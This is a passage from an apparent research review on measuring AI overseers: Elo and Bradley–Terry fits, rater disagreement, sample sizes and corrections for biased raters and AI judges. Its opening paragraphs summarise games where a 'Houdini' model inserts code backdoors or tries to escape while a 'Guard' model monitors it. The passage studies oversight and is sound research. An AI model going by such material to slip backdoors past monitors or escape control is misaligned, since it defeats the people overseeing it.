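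For each game, Engels and colleagues recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini. They then fitted two Elo scores for each AI model, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. A Guard with a score 100 points above a Houdini's should win 64% of their games. Guards never play each other, so they can be compared only by their results against the same Houdinis. If one Guard were unusually good at catching a particular Houdini, a single score could not represent that.

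Engels and colleagues then relate these scores to general ability, using each model's Chatbot Arena rating. They assume that a model's score in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when more ability no longer helps. This lets them estimate how a Guard would do against a Houdini with a much higher rating. They also consider a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, and multiply the chances of success at each step. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that the best chain succeeds 10.0% of the time in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the escape game.

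Those percentages depend on much more than a good fit to the original games. The straight-line relationship must hold for the stronger models, and once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of success at the next step must not depend on how they succeeded. Chatbot Arena ratings must also measure general ability, although they are themselves Bradley–Terry scores fitted to people's preferences. Engels and colleagues call them an imperfect proxy and suggest that human preferences may explain some of the irregularities among weaker models.

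A score can also combine different abilities. In the backdoor game, the Houdini wins only if its program passes the original tests, produces a wrong output on an input it has chosen, and escapes the Guard's suspicion. More capable models had higher Houdini scores, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection, so they won more because they wrote working backdoors more often. A Guard could therefore lose more games to stronger opponents without getting worse at spotting backdoors.

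### Checking the fit

One way to check the Bradley–Terry model is to fit it to some of the comparisons and predict the rest. Huang and colleagues did this for eight categories of question, and compared the results with predictions based on each pair's own win rate in the fitting data. The Bradley–Terry predictions were slightly better on average with both judges. But with GPT-5 as the judge, four diagnostics, including this one, together indicated that the model was likely wrong in two categories and possibly wrong in two more.

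These results are compatible. With 20 competitors, the model estimates only 19 differences in score, whereas the benchmark estimates 190 win rates, each from much less data. A slightly wrong model can predict better than noisy win rates, though its advantage would shrink as votes accumulated. Huang and colleagues got fewer warnings after removing the question wordings with the most cycles, but partly because this removed the evidence against the model. They also caution that a judge with a stable bias can be perfectly consistent. If every rater prefers longer critiques, the Bradley–Terry model may fit very well and rank the overseers by the length of their critiques.

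To test whether the model works for an untested pair, researchers can leave out every comparison between two overseers, fit the model to the others, and then predict the missing win rate. Predicting new votes on pairs that are already in the data doesn't test this. If researchers leave out A against B in the cycle of three, the model predicts that B will beat A 80% of the time, because B beats C at odds of two to one and C beats A at the same odds. B actually beats A 33% of the time.

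Using several baselines is a similar test, because the Elo gap between two overseers should be the same whichever baseline is used. CriticGPT's 62.7% win rate against ChatGPT puts ChatGPT almost level with the unassisted contractors, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the human-machine team would beat ChatGPT 60.3% of the time. If the true rate were 70%, no single score for each overseer could fit the results, because the team would lead CriticGPT by 57 points with ChatGPT as the baseline but trail it by 18 with unassisted contractors.

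The most direct check is to compare every pair. This takes a lot of work with 20 AI models, which make 190 pairs, but four overseers make only six. A rater who scores critiques from all four side by side makes all six comparisons at once. Researchers can then report each pair's observed win rate next to the one the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

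## Disagreement among raters and the precision of a win rate

Even a win rate that researchers observe directly, without fitting any model, is an average over raters and programs. Suppose raters prefer overseer A's critiques to overseer B's in 60% of comparisons, with no ties. At least three very different situations would produce that number:

- **Fixed camps.** 60% of raters prefer A's critique of every program, and the other 40% always prefer B's.
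- **Noise.** Every rater has a 60% chance of choosing A, on every program and on every occasion.
- **Mixed programs.** All raters prefer A's critique on the same 60% of programs and B's on the rest.

If raters fall into fixed camps, a team might offer both kinds of critique and let people choose. If the preferred critique varies by program, the team should find out what B does better and on which code. If the disagreement is noise, the difference between A and B may be hard to see.

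Repeated ratings can distinguish the three. This table gives the share of cases in which two ratings of the same pair of critiques should agree:

| | Two different raters | One rater, asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camps | 52% | 100% |
| Noise | 52% | 52% |
| Mixed programs | 100% | 100% |

The 52% is the chance that both ratings favor A (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%) plus the chance that both favor B (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%). A study needs to repeat comparisons with both other raters and the same rater, because asking other raters can't separate fixed camps from noise, and asking the same rater again can't separate fixed camps from mixed programs. CriticGPT's raters often disagreed about which critique was better, so that study wasn't a pure case of mixed programs. But their disagreement doesn't show whether they had different tastes or were unsure.

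Real raters fall in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. If ties are ignored, a rater who picks their usual favorite in each pair 80% of the time would also agree with their own earlier choices 68% of the time. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Still, slight preferences were less stable, and an aid that makes a small difference will mostly produce slight preferences.

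AI judges also disagree with one another. Those that Yagubyan tested agreed only 76% of the time, less often than each matched its own most common verdict. It is easier for a judge to match its most common verdict than for any two of its runs to agree, so the gap may overstate how much the judges' standards differ. For comparison, Yagubyan cites human agreement rates of 81% on the benchmark MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena.

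Disagreement also matters when a study reports the majority verdict of several raters. If three new raters judge each program, A wins the majority 64.8% of the time under noise or fixed camps, but 60% of the time with mixed programs. The same raters and critiques can produce a win rate of 60% or 65%, depending on whether researchers count individual votes or majority verdicts.

### An expert minority

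Suppose 80% of raters are novices, who prefer A's critiques 70% of the time, and 20% are experts, who prefer them only 20% of the time. The overall win rate is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

A therefore wins the study even though experts choose B four times out of five. If each choice is an independent draw at these rates, two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time, the same rate as under noise. The difference between experts and novices is visible only if the study records which raters are experts. Two experts agree 68% of the time and two novices 58%, but an expert and a novice agree only 38% of the time.

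The win rate also depends on which raters the researchers hire. The same critiques would have a win rate of 70% if none of the raters were experts and 50% if 40% of them were.

In practice, experts and novices may differ much less. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed 10,461 comparisons of AI responses, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. When the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But these reversals largely cancelled out. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and their order stayed the same.

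That stability is partly due to how far apart those six models were. Jha estimates that if the leaderboard had ten models spread over the same range, changing the raters would alter the order of at least two of them in 86% of cases. Two oversight aids a couple of points apart could likewise swap places. Jha's data also concern general AI responses, and the gap between experts and novices might be larger for subtle bugs, which novices are more likely to miss.

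### Whose preference should count

The argument for using experts is that whether a critique catches an error is a question of fact. If B's critique identifies a real security hole and A's misses it, most novices preferring A's critique doesn't make it more complete. Hiring more novices would only make the estimate of their preference more precise. Replacing people with an AI judge might not help either, since all three AI judges Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points.

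The case for representative raters is that they resemble the people who will use the critique. An expert may like a one-line note that names the bug, while the contractor who must act on it needs an explanation. A critique that only experts understand could leave most reviewers' verdicts unchanged. Experts also differ among themselves. The two experts in Jha's data disagreed on 50.1% of items, and an expert in Python may know little about cryptography.

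When the aim is to catch errors, these arguments support giving the two groups different jobs. Experts can better judge whether a critique's claims are true and what it missed. Representative reviewers can show whether the critique helps people like them, but the best evidence of this is the verdicts they reach using it, rather than their preferences between critiques.

When preferences are a matter of taste, a simple majority can serve people badly. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) compare two imaginary populations ranking six AI models. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second has ten equal groups with ten different rankings, chosen so that people again split 60 to 40 on every pair of models. Because the pairwise results are identical, a Bradley–Terry leaderboard puts *a*, *b*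 and *c* on top both times. In the second population, each person's favorite is one of those three, but in the first, they are the three models that 40% of people like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose leaderboards that give large minorities a model they like near the top. Their method collects several comparisons from each person, because isolated votes can't distinguish the two populations. In oversight, serving large minorities would be a good reason to offer both brief and detailed critiques, but not to balance true claims about bugs with false ones that a minority finds convincing.

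### Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters differ in ways a Bradley–Terry model omits, the fitted scores rank competitors by their Borda count, which is a competitor's average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common. It applies to any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a preference but is missing from the fitted model, such as the rater's identity or mood.

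For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three overseers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Overseer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both of its opponents, and there is no cycle. But B has the highest average win rate, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. It predicts that B will beat A in 57.6% of comparisons, although raters prefer A in 60%.

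The scores must follow the order of the win totals because, at the best fit, each overseer's predicted total equals its actual total. If one overseer has a higher score than another, its predicted chance of winning is higher against every opponent they share and better than even when the two meet. Its predicted total, and therefore its actual total, must also be higher.

B ranks first only because the study included C. Without C, A would have ranked first with a 60% win rate. Adding a weak overseer to a study can therefore reverse the order of two others even if no rater changes their mind. This also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If A's supporters all pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. This would be hard for raters who don't know who wrote each critique.

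Ranking B first may be correct. 40% of raters put A last, and none put B last. If those 40% are experts who noticed that A misses serious bugs, B is probably the better overseer. But the fitted scores would be the same if those raters were careless, so we can't tell from the ranking which group to trust.

### Strength of preference

Like any win rate, a Borda count gives little weight to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the money. The paper proves that if the relevant context is hidden, no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone.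 This limit is similar to Whitfill and Slocum's.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that asking the same person about the same task repeatedly can solve this problem under certain assumptions. The paper assumes that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, so someone with a strong preference chooses more consistently. The logarithm of a person's odds of choosing A then measures how strongly they prefer it.

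In the expert example, suppose that experts choose A only 2% of the time instead of 20%. A still wins overall, with a win rate of 56.4%. But the novices' log odds are +0.85 and the experts' are −3.89, which gives a weighted average of −0.10. By this measure, the raters as a whole slightly favor B. We could not learn this from a single comparison per person, which would give us only the overall win rate.

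The number of repetitions per person and task needn't be large. Aiyer and Shao prove that it has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between any two competitors. Each time the gap halves, a study needs roughly the same number of extra repetitions, but it also needs many more people and tasks. Chatbot Arena's early data had far too few repetitions, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

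The assumptions are harder to meet with people than with simulated raters. Someone who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it, which looks like a strong preference. Experts may also choose consistently because a difference is obvious to them, even if it is unimportant.

### Different voters and unreliable judges

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) looks for coherent groups in about 89,000 Chatbot Arena votes across 116 languages. It reports that most of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each vote for one model over another is matched by a vote the other way. This is weaker evidence of conflicting groups than it may seem. At a 60% win rate, 40 of every 100 votes go to the loser and cancel 40 of the winner's 60, so 80% of votes cancel even if all voters have the same preferences and their disagreement is only noise.

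Their stronger evidence comes from fitting a separate ranking to each language, which distinguished the models much more clearly than the global ranking did. Small groups of votes can produce large gaps by chance, but random groups separated the models much less than language groups did. But the data do not identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues could not check whether individuals were consistent. The HUMAINE leaderboard, one of the datasets in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), records each voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. An oversight study could similarly record raters' programming experience.

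Other researchers treat disagreement mainly as a difference in reliability. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, combine the preferences of several AI judges by giving each judge *k* its own parameter *σ*ₖ:

P(judge *k* prefers 1 to 2) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)/*σ*ₖ))

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores of the two outputs. A judge with a small *σ*ₖ responds sharply to differences in quality, while one with a large *σ*ₖ is close to guessing. The method estimates the scores and the judges' reliability together, without human labels. On standard text-evaluation datasets, it ranked outputs better than averaging the judges did. The judges it rated as reliable also tended to have fewer cycles in their preferences.

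This works well when judges share a standard and some apply it more carefully, but it could fail badly when the experts are a minority. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates each rater's ability from how well their choices fit the overall ranking, and assumes that most raters are responsible. A rater who tends to choose the lower-ranked side gets a negative ability, and the method warns or excludes them. In the example above, the novices would put A on top, the experts would get negative abilities, and excluding them would raise A's win rate from 60% to 70%.

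*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) instead separates a judge's sensitivity from consistent differences in what judges prefer. This separation could reveal the experts as a distinct group, but deciding whether they are right would still require outside evidence, such as a test suite.

### From a 69% interval to a 95% one

Even with identical raters, a win rate from a limited number of comparisons is uncertain. McAleese and colleagues give a 60.4% win rate for the assisted contractors, with a 69% interval of 58.0% to 62.8%. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

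If the errors are roughly normal, a 69% interval extends about 1.015 standard errors on each side. Here that distance is 2.4 points, so the standard error is about 2.36 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.6 points, on each side. It runs from 55.8% to 65.0%, which still excludes 50%.

The study doesn't report how many comparisons produced this figure, but the number can be estimated from the interval. With *n* independent comparisons and no ties, the standard error of a win rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so a standard error of 2.36 points implies an *n* of about 430. If some comparisons were ties counted as half a win, the implied number would be smaller.

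### Several ratings from one person

That calculation treats every comparison as independent, which may not be true of comparisons made by the same rater. Side-by-side comparison cancels out a rater's general leniency but not their tastes, so a rater who likes thorough critiques may favor the assisted reviewer again and again.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which repeated ratings from the same people increase the variance:

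design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of ratings per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. Suppose the 430 ratings came from 20 raters, or 21.5 each, with a correlation of 0.1. At a 60.4% win rate, this correlation means the raters' individual win rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 20.5 = 3.05, so the 430 ratings contain only as much information as 141 independent ones. The interval becomes √3.05 ≈ 1.75 times as wide and runs from roughly 52% to 68%. With a correlation of 0.2, the interval would just reach 50%.

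The number of raters (20) and the correlation are assumptions, since the study reports neither. McAleese and colleagues obtained their interval by bootstrapping, or recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data. The published interval already allows for this problem if they resampled whole raters, but it is probably too narrow if they resampled individual comparisons.

With only twenty raters, the correlation itself is also hard to estimate. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested intervals for data with several texts per person. The intervals were accurate only when the sample size was divided by the design effect and the calculation used a *t* distribution, which allows for the small number of people. In the example, this widens the interval slightly further, to about 52–69%. *GYROval* (2026)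 cites a common guideline of at least 50 groups (here, raters) for standard corrections that estimate the clustering from the data. With 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate produce false positives 8 to 12% of the time.

The precision of the win rate depends on which of the three situations produced the 430 ratings. Under pure noise, all 430 count, and the interval is 55.8% to 65.0%. With fixed camps, each person's ratings after the first add nothing, so the sample is effectively 20 people and the interval is about 39% to 82%. With mixed programs, extra raters for the same program add nothing, so if about ten people judged each of 43 programs, the sample is effectively 43 programs and the interval is about 46% to 75%.

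When raters differ, adding raters improves precision more than collecting more ratings from the same people. With a correlation of 0.1, doubling the number of ratings from 430 to 860 with the same 20 raters would narrow the margin of error from 8.1 points to 7.5. Spreading the original 430 ratings over 40 raters would narrow it to 6.5. This does not apply to a company that wants to know only what its own 20 raters prefer, because differences among those raters are then part of what it is measuring and not a source of sampling error.

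Asking one AI judge repeatedly has a similar limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Repetition reduces the effect of randomness in the judge's ratings, but the judge usually repeats its mistakes.

### How many judgments are enough

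In January 2026, Lee gave a formula for planning a study's size. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real preference, the approximate number of decisive judgments is

*n* ≈ 2.63/*δ*²

where *δ* is the distance between the true decisive win rate and 50%. Halving that distance quadruples the number of judgments.

| True decisive win rate | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
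| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |

These numbers exclude ties, so a study in which half the comparisons are ties needs twice as many comparisons. They are also only large enough to show that a preference exists. Measuring a 60% win rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,300 independent judgments.

Lee found that 6 of 34 Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes had win rates within ten points of 50%. Three of them would need more than 500 judgments to show a significant difference. On BigCodeArena, where people compare AI-written code and can see it run, 41% of comparisons were that close. When a study of such a close pair finds no significant difference, the most likely explanation may be that the study was too small.

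Lee suggests estimating *δ* from a pilot with 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's example, a pilot with 50 judgments and a 56% win rate implies a full study of 731 judgments. But the 95% interval for such a pilot runs from about 42% to 70%. The full study would need 66 judgments if the true rate were 70%, but more than 26,000 if it were 51%. A pilot this small can identify a large effect, but it estimates the size of a small one poorly. It may be safer to choose the smallest preference that would matter and plan the study to detect it.

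The formula assumes independent judgments. Lee checked whether votes on the same prompt were correlated and found almost no effect, but Chatbot Arena users rarely submit the same prompt. That check didn't cover repeated votes by the same person, which are a much bigger concern when a few contractors do all the rating.

With a within-rater correlation of 0.1, 20 raters can't provide more information than 200 independent judgments, however many comparisons they make. This limit is the number of raters divided by the correlation. Detecting a 60% win rate reliably takes 263 independent judgments, so 20 raters are too few. Fifty raters could provide enough information with about 500 decisive comparisons, or ten each.

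## Inferring accuracy when raters make mistakes

More raters make a win rate more precise, but they can't remove a mistake that most raters share. Getting from a precise win rate to a claim about overseer accuracy takes an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Raters preferred overseer A's work to overseer B's.
2. Raters prefer work because it is more correct.
3. Raters can tell which work is more correct.
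4. So A is the more accurate overseer.

### The three premises

The first premise is about average preferences, so unstable individual preferences are not enough to refute it. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the test without changing anything. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

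The second premise is more doubtful, because raters also like critiques that are clear, detailed or well organized. A defender could reply that these qualities often accompany correctness, and that a study can tell raters to put accuracy first. Yorke gave GPT-4.1 that instruction. It changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts, 6.7 points more than ordinary variation between runs would explain, but the overall score moved by only half a point. GPT-4.1 may already have been giving accuracy most of the weight, or the changes may have cancelled out again, but neither explanation would show that its choices were correct.

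The third premise seems to conflict with the reason for studying oversight, which is that people often can't tell whether an AI's work is correct. The best reply is that comparing two pieces of work is easier than judging one alone, which *J4R* (2025) suggests is true of AI judges as well as people. Guan and Du tested this by having AI judges pick the best of eight solutions, either by comparing two at a time or by approving or rejecting each one separately on the same criteria. Comparison gave better results in all 15 combinations of model and task, though some differences were small. For example, when judging GPT-5.2's answers to one kind of chess question, the judges picked a correct answer 70% of the time with comparisons and 62% with separate approvals. The judges were weaker than GPT-5.2, which is encouraging for oversight.

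Although the task was easier, those judges still made many mistakes when choosing between a right and a wrong solution. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how often raters make mistakes and which overseer those mistakes favor.

### Mistakes that favor neither side

We consider only the items on which one overseer is truly better. If the overseers give verdicts of "sound" or "faulty", these are the discordant items, where the two verdicts differ and so exactly one must be right. Researchers can find these items without ground truth.

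Suppose A is better on a share *p* of these items, and raters choose the better side with probability *r*, whichever side that is. A then wins in two ways. Either A is better and the rater is right, or B is better and the rater is wrong:

observed win rate = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed win rate + *r* − 1)/(2*r* − 1)

If the observed win rate is 60.4% and raters are right 70% of the time, *p* is 0.304/0.4, or 76%. Other values of *r* give these results:

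| Raters right (*r*) | A truly better (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60.4% |
| 90% | 63.0% |
| 80% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 76.0% |
| 65% | 84.7% |
| 60.4% | 100% |

Mistakes of this kind pull the win rate toward 50%, so the true advantage is larger than it looks. If 20% of items are discordant, a *p* of 60.4% means an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points, and a *p* of 76% means 10.4 points.

The table stops at 60.4% because *r* can't be lower than A's win rate. Even if A were better on every item, it would win only as often as raters were right. This bound assumes that raters do better than chance. If they were right only 30% of the time, a 60.4% win rate would mean that A was better on 24% of items.

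Published win rates usually also include items on which the overseers' verdicts agree, where raters must be choosing between the critiques for some reason other than which verdict is right. Suppose the verdicts agree on 80% of items, and raters prefer A's critique on 63% of those. If raters split evenly on the other 20%, A's overall win rate is 0.8 × 63% + 0.2 × 50% = 60.4%, even though the two overseers could be equally accurate.

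### Mistakes that favor one side

Raters may also find it easier to recognize the better side when it is A than when it is B, for instance because A writes more persuasively. Let *r*ₐ be the probability that they are right when A is better, and *r*ᵦ the probability when B is better. Then

observed win rate = *p r*ₐ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*ᵦ)

*Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) uses this formula to show that an imperfect AI judge's win rates are generally biased.

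Suppose A is better on only 40% of the items. Raters are right 90% of the time when A is better, but only 59.3% of the time when B is. A's win rate is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.407 = 0.604

A's win rate is again 60.4%, but B is now the more accurate overseer. Measuring the raters' overall accuracy would not have revealed this reversal, because they are right on 71.6% of items here and were right on 70% in the earlier case, where A was better on 76% of items.

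So a win rate alone doesn't even determine which overseer is more accurate. If A and B are equally good, a gap of 20.8 points between *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ produces a 60.4% win rate. If we assume only that raters do no worse than chance on either kind of item, *p* could be anything from 20.8% to 100%.

### Length, formatting and tone

Raters' mistakes do seem to favor one side in practice, and length is probably the best-documented cause. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write versions of legal work at three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate) and asked 51 lawyers to evaluate them. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality version in 66.9% of comparisons. But that version was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, so a rater who always picked the longer text would have chosen the higher-quality version much more often than the lawyers did.

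To separate the two, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers return for 300 more comparisons. Each lawyer compared an excellent version they had seen before with a new lower-quality version that was longer. The excellent versions' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent versions would win about 57% of comparisons at equal length, so length accounts for about two-thirds of their original lead over 50%. That share is uncertain because only 12 lawyers took part.

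Raters' preference for longer text may not be entirely a mistake, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the lower-quality versions may have changed more than their length. But a bias of this size could make the worse system win most comparisons. Suppose raters of critiques were right 70.3% of the time when the better critique was longer and 43.7% when it was shorter, and that A always wrote the longer one. If A and B were equally good, A would win 63.3% of comparisons. A 60.4% win rate would mean that A was better on only 29% of items. In the CriticGPT study, people wrote shorter critiques than the models did, so a preference for length would probably have helped the assisted contractors, although raters were instructed to value concision.

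Other studies found the same pattern without changing the texts. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where people voted on AI models' answers, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. The voters preferred complete and detailed answers, so length may partly have been a sign of quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers were also longer in clinical comparisons, even though preferred answers tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria. AI judges may favor length even more than people do. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with people's choices between long-form answers in 419 cases, and in 248 of them it chose the long answer and people chose the concise one.

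Formatting seems to matter less. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French government. After controlling for which model wrote each answer and for other features, such as length and vocabulary, it found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. That raises the win rate in an otherwise even contest from 50% to 52.6%. Reaching 60.4% would take a difference of about four standard deviations.

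Small advantages can still change a ranking. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But Zilinskas and colleagues did not find that the adjusted ranking matched independent benchmarks better. They recommend publishing both rankings, since removing the effect of length may also remove credit for being thorough.

Confident wording can make mistakes harder to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment and asked whether its reasoning contained an error. They had inserted errors into most of the explanations and varied how certain the wording sounded. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39%, but hardly changed how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the AI.

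Participants also noticed some kinds of error more than others. They reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. If the same is true of code critiques, raters will notice when a critique invents a bug more often than when it misses one. Their mistakes would then favor an overseer who reports too little, which in the CriticGPT study would have helped the unassisted contractors. So we can't assume that every bias favors the AI-assisted side.

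AI judges also favor answers that sound confident. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers sound more assertive, and outcomes shifted toward that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points with the study's baseline prompt. With a different prompt, the shift was 2 points or less, so better instructions may remove much of this bias.

### Correcting a win rate with a labeled sample

Researchers can measure raters' mistakes by finding out which side is truly better on a sample of items, for instance by running a test suite. Sensitivity is the share of items with A truly better on which raters picked A. Specificity is the share with B truly better on which they picked B. These are estimates of *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, and solving the earlier formula for *p* gives

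*p* = (observed win rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is using results from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and provide a confidence interval.

Suppose a team has 430 comparisons of discordant items, with a 60.4% win rate for A, and labels another 200 discordant items.

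| Truly better side | Labeled items | Raters picked A | Raters picked B | Raters right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90.0% (sensitivity) |
| B | 120 | 49 | 71 | 59.2% (specificity) |

The corrected estimate is

*p* = (0.604 + 0.592 − 1)/(0.900 + 0.592 − 1) = 0.196/0.492 = 39.8%

If 20% of all items are discordant, A's accuracy is about 4 points lower than B's, even though A won most of the comparisons.

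The correction also adds uncertainty. Dividing by 0.492 roughly doubles the sampling error in the win rate, and the estimates of sensitivity and specificity add more. With the interval formula that Lee and colleagues use, the 95% interval for *p* runs from about 24% to 55%. Because that range includes 50%, the team can no longer claim that A is better, or conclude that B is.

In this example, the team might do better to ignore the raters. A was better on 80 of the 200 labeled items, or 40%. If those items are a random sample of the discordant items, the interval is about 33% to 47%, which is narrower than the corrected interval and excludes 50%. The correction is more useful when the labeled items are not representative. If they are programs with planted bugs, for instance, A may be better on a different share of them than in ordinary code. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still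 works in such cases if the raters' error rates are the same in both sets. The correction can also be worthwhile when an accurate AI judge can make very many comparisons cheaply.

Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends for AI judges, combines the two sources. It starts with the result from a representative labeled sample and adjusts it if the raters' win rate was different on the unlabeled items:

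estimate = labeled result + *λ* × (win rate on unlabeled items − win rate on labeled items)

The weight *λ* depends on how well the raters' choices predict the labels. In the example, raters preferred A on 121 of the 200 labeled items, or 60.5%, and on 60.4% of the unlabeled items. These rates are almost identical, so the estimate stays at about 40% regardless of *λ*.

An AI judge's results still need correcting even when researchers report that it usually agrees with people. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a small but consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real effect when there is little random variation to hide it.

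### When the correction fails

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for perfect raters and 0 for raters who do no better than chance. When *J* is close to 0, a small error in the measured rates can change the corrected result a lot, so the formula can't reliably correct for the mistakes of very poor raters.

A team can also go wrong by borrowing error rates from a different comparison. Suppose the team above had used a sensitivity and specificity of 75% each, taken from an earlier study in which both overseers wrote critiques of similar length. The formula would give a *p* of 0.354/0.5, or 70.8%. The true value is about 40%, so the corrected figure is further from it than the uncorrected 60.4%.

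Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a judge's error rates can differ sharply between the systems being compared. AI judges marked answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as right or wrong. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than chance. In the main study, which covered mathematics and biology, applying one set of error rates to both models produced at least one confident result with the wrong sign. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference in *J* between the models made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

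Researchers can address this by labeling answers from each system and checking whether the judge's error rates are similar. For pairwise comparisons, they should label items from the same two overseers and measure sensitivity and specificity separately. Even then, the items that are easiest to label may also be the easiest for raters to judge, which would make the raters look more reliable than they are.

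Gao and colleagues define the "true" win rate as what an average human expert would prefer. Correcting an AI judge toward that standard therefore estimates what experts prefer, including any preference for long answers. To estimate accuracy, researchers need labels that record which overseer was right.

### When a win rate is an accuracy

If the overseer chooses between a known right answer and a known wrong one, the right answer's win rate is the overseer's pairwise accuracy, so we don't need to infer accuracy from preferences. But a code reviewer normally sees one program and has to approve or reject it.

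Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, connects the two tasks. Suppose an overseer scores every answer by how sound it seems and approves those that score above some threshold. With a lower threshold, the overseer approves more right answers and more wrong ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of right answers approved against the share of wrong answers approved, at every possible threshold.

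The area under this curve equals the overseer's pairwise accuracy. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* (Purushothaman and Casagrande, 2013) gives a short derivation. If a wrong answer scores *s*, the chance that a random right answer beats it is the share of right answers scoring above *s*, which is the height of the ROC curve at threshold *s*. Averaging this chance over all wrong answers gives the average height of the curve, which equals the area because the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1.

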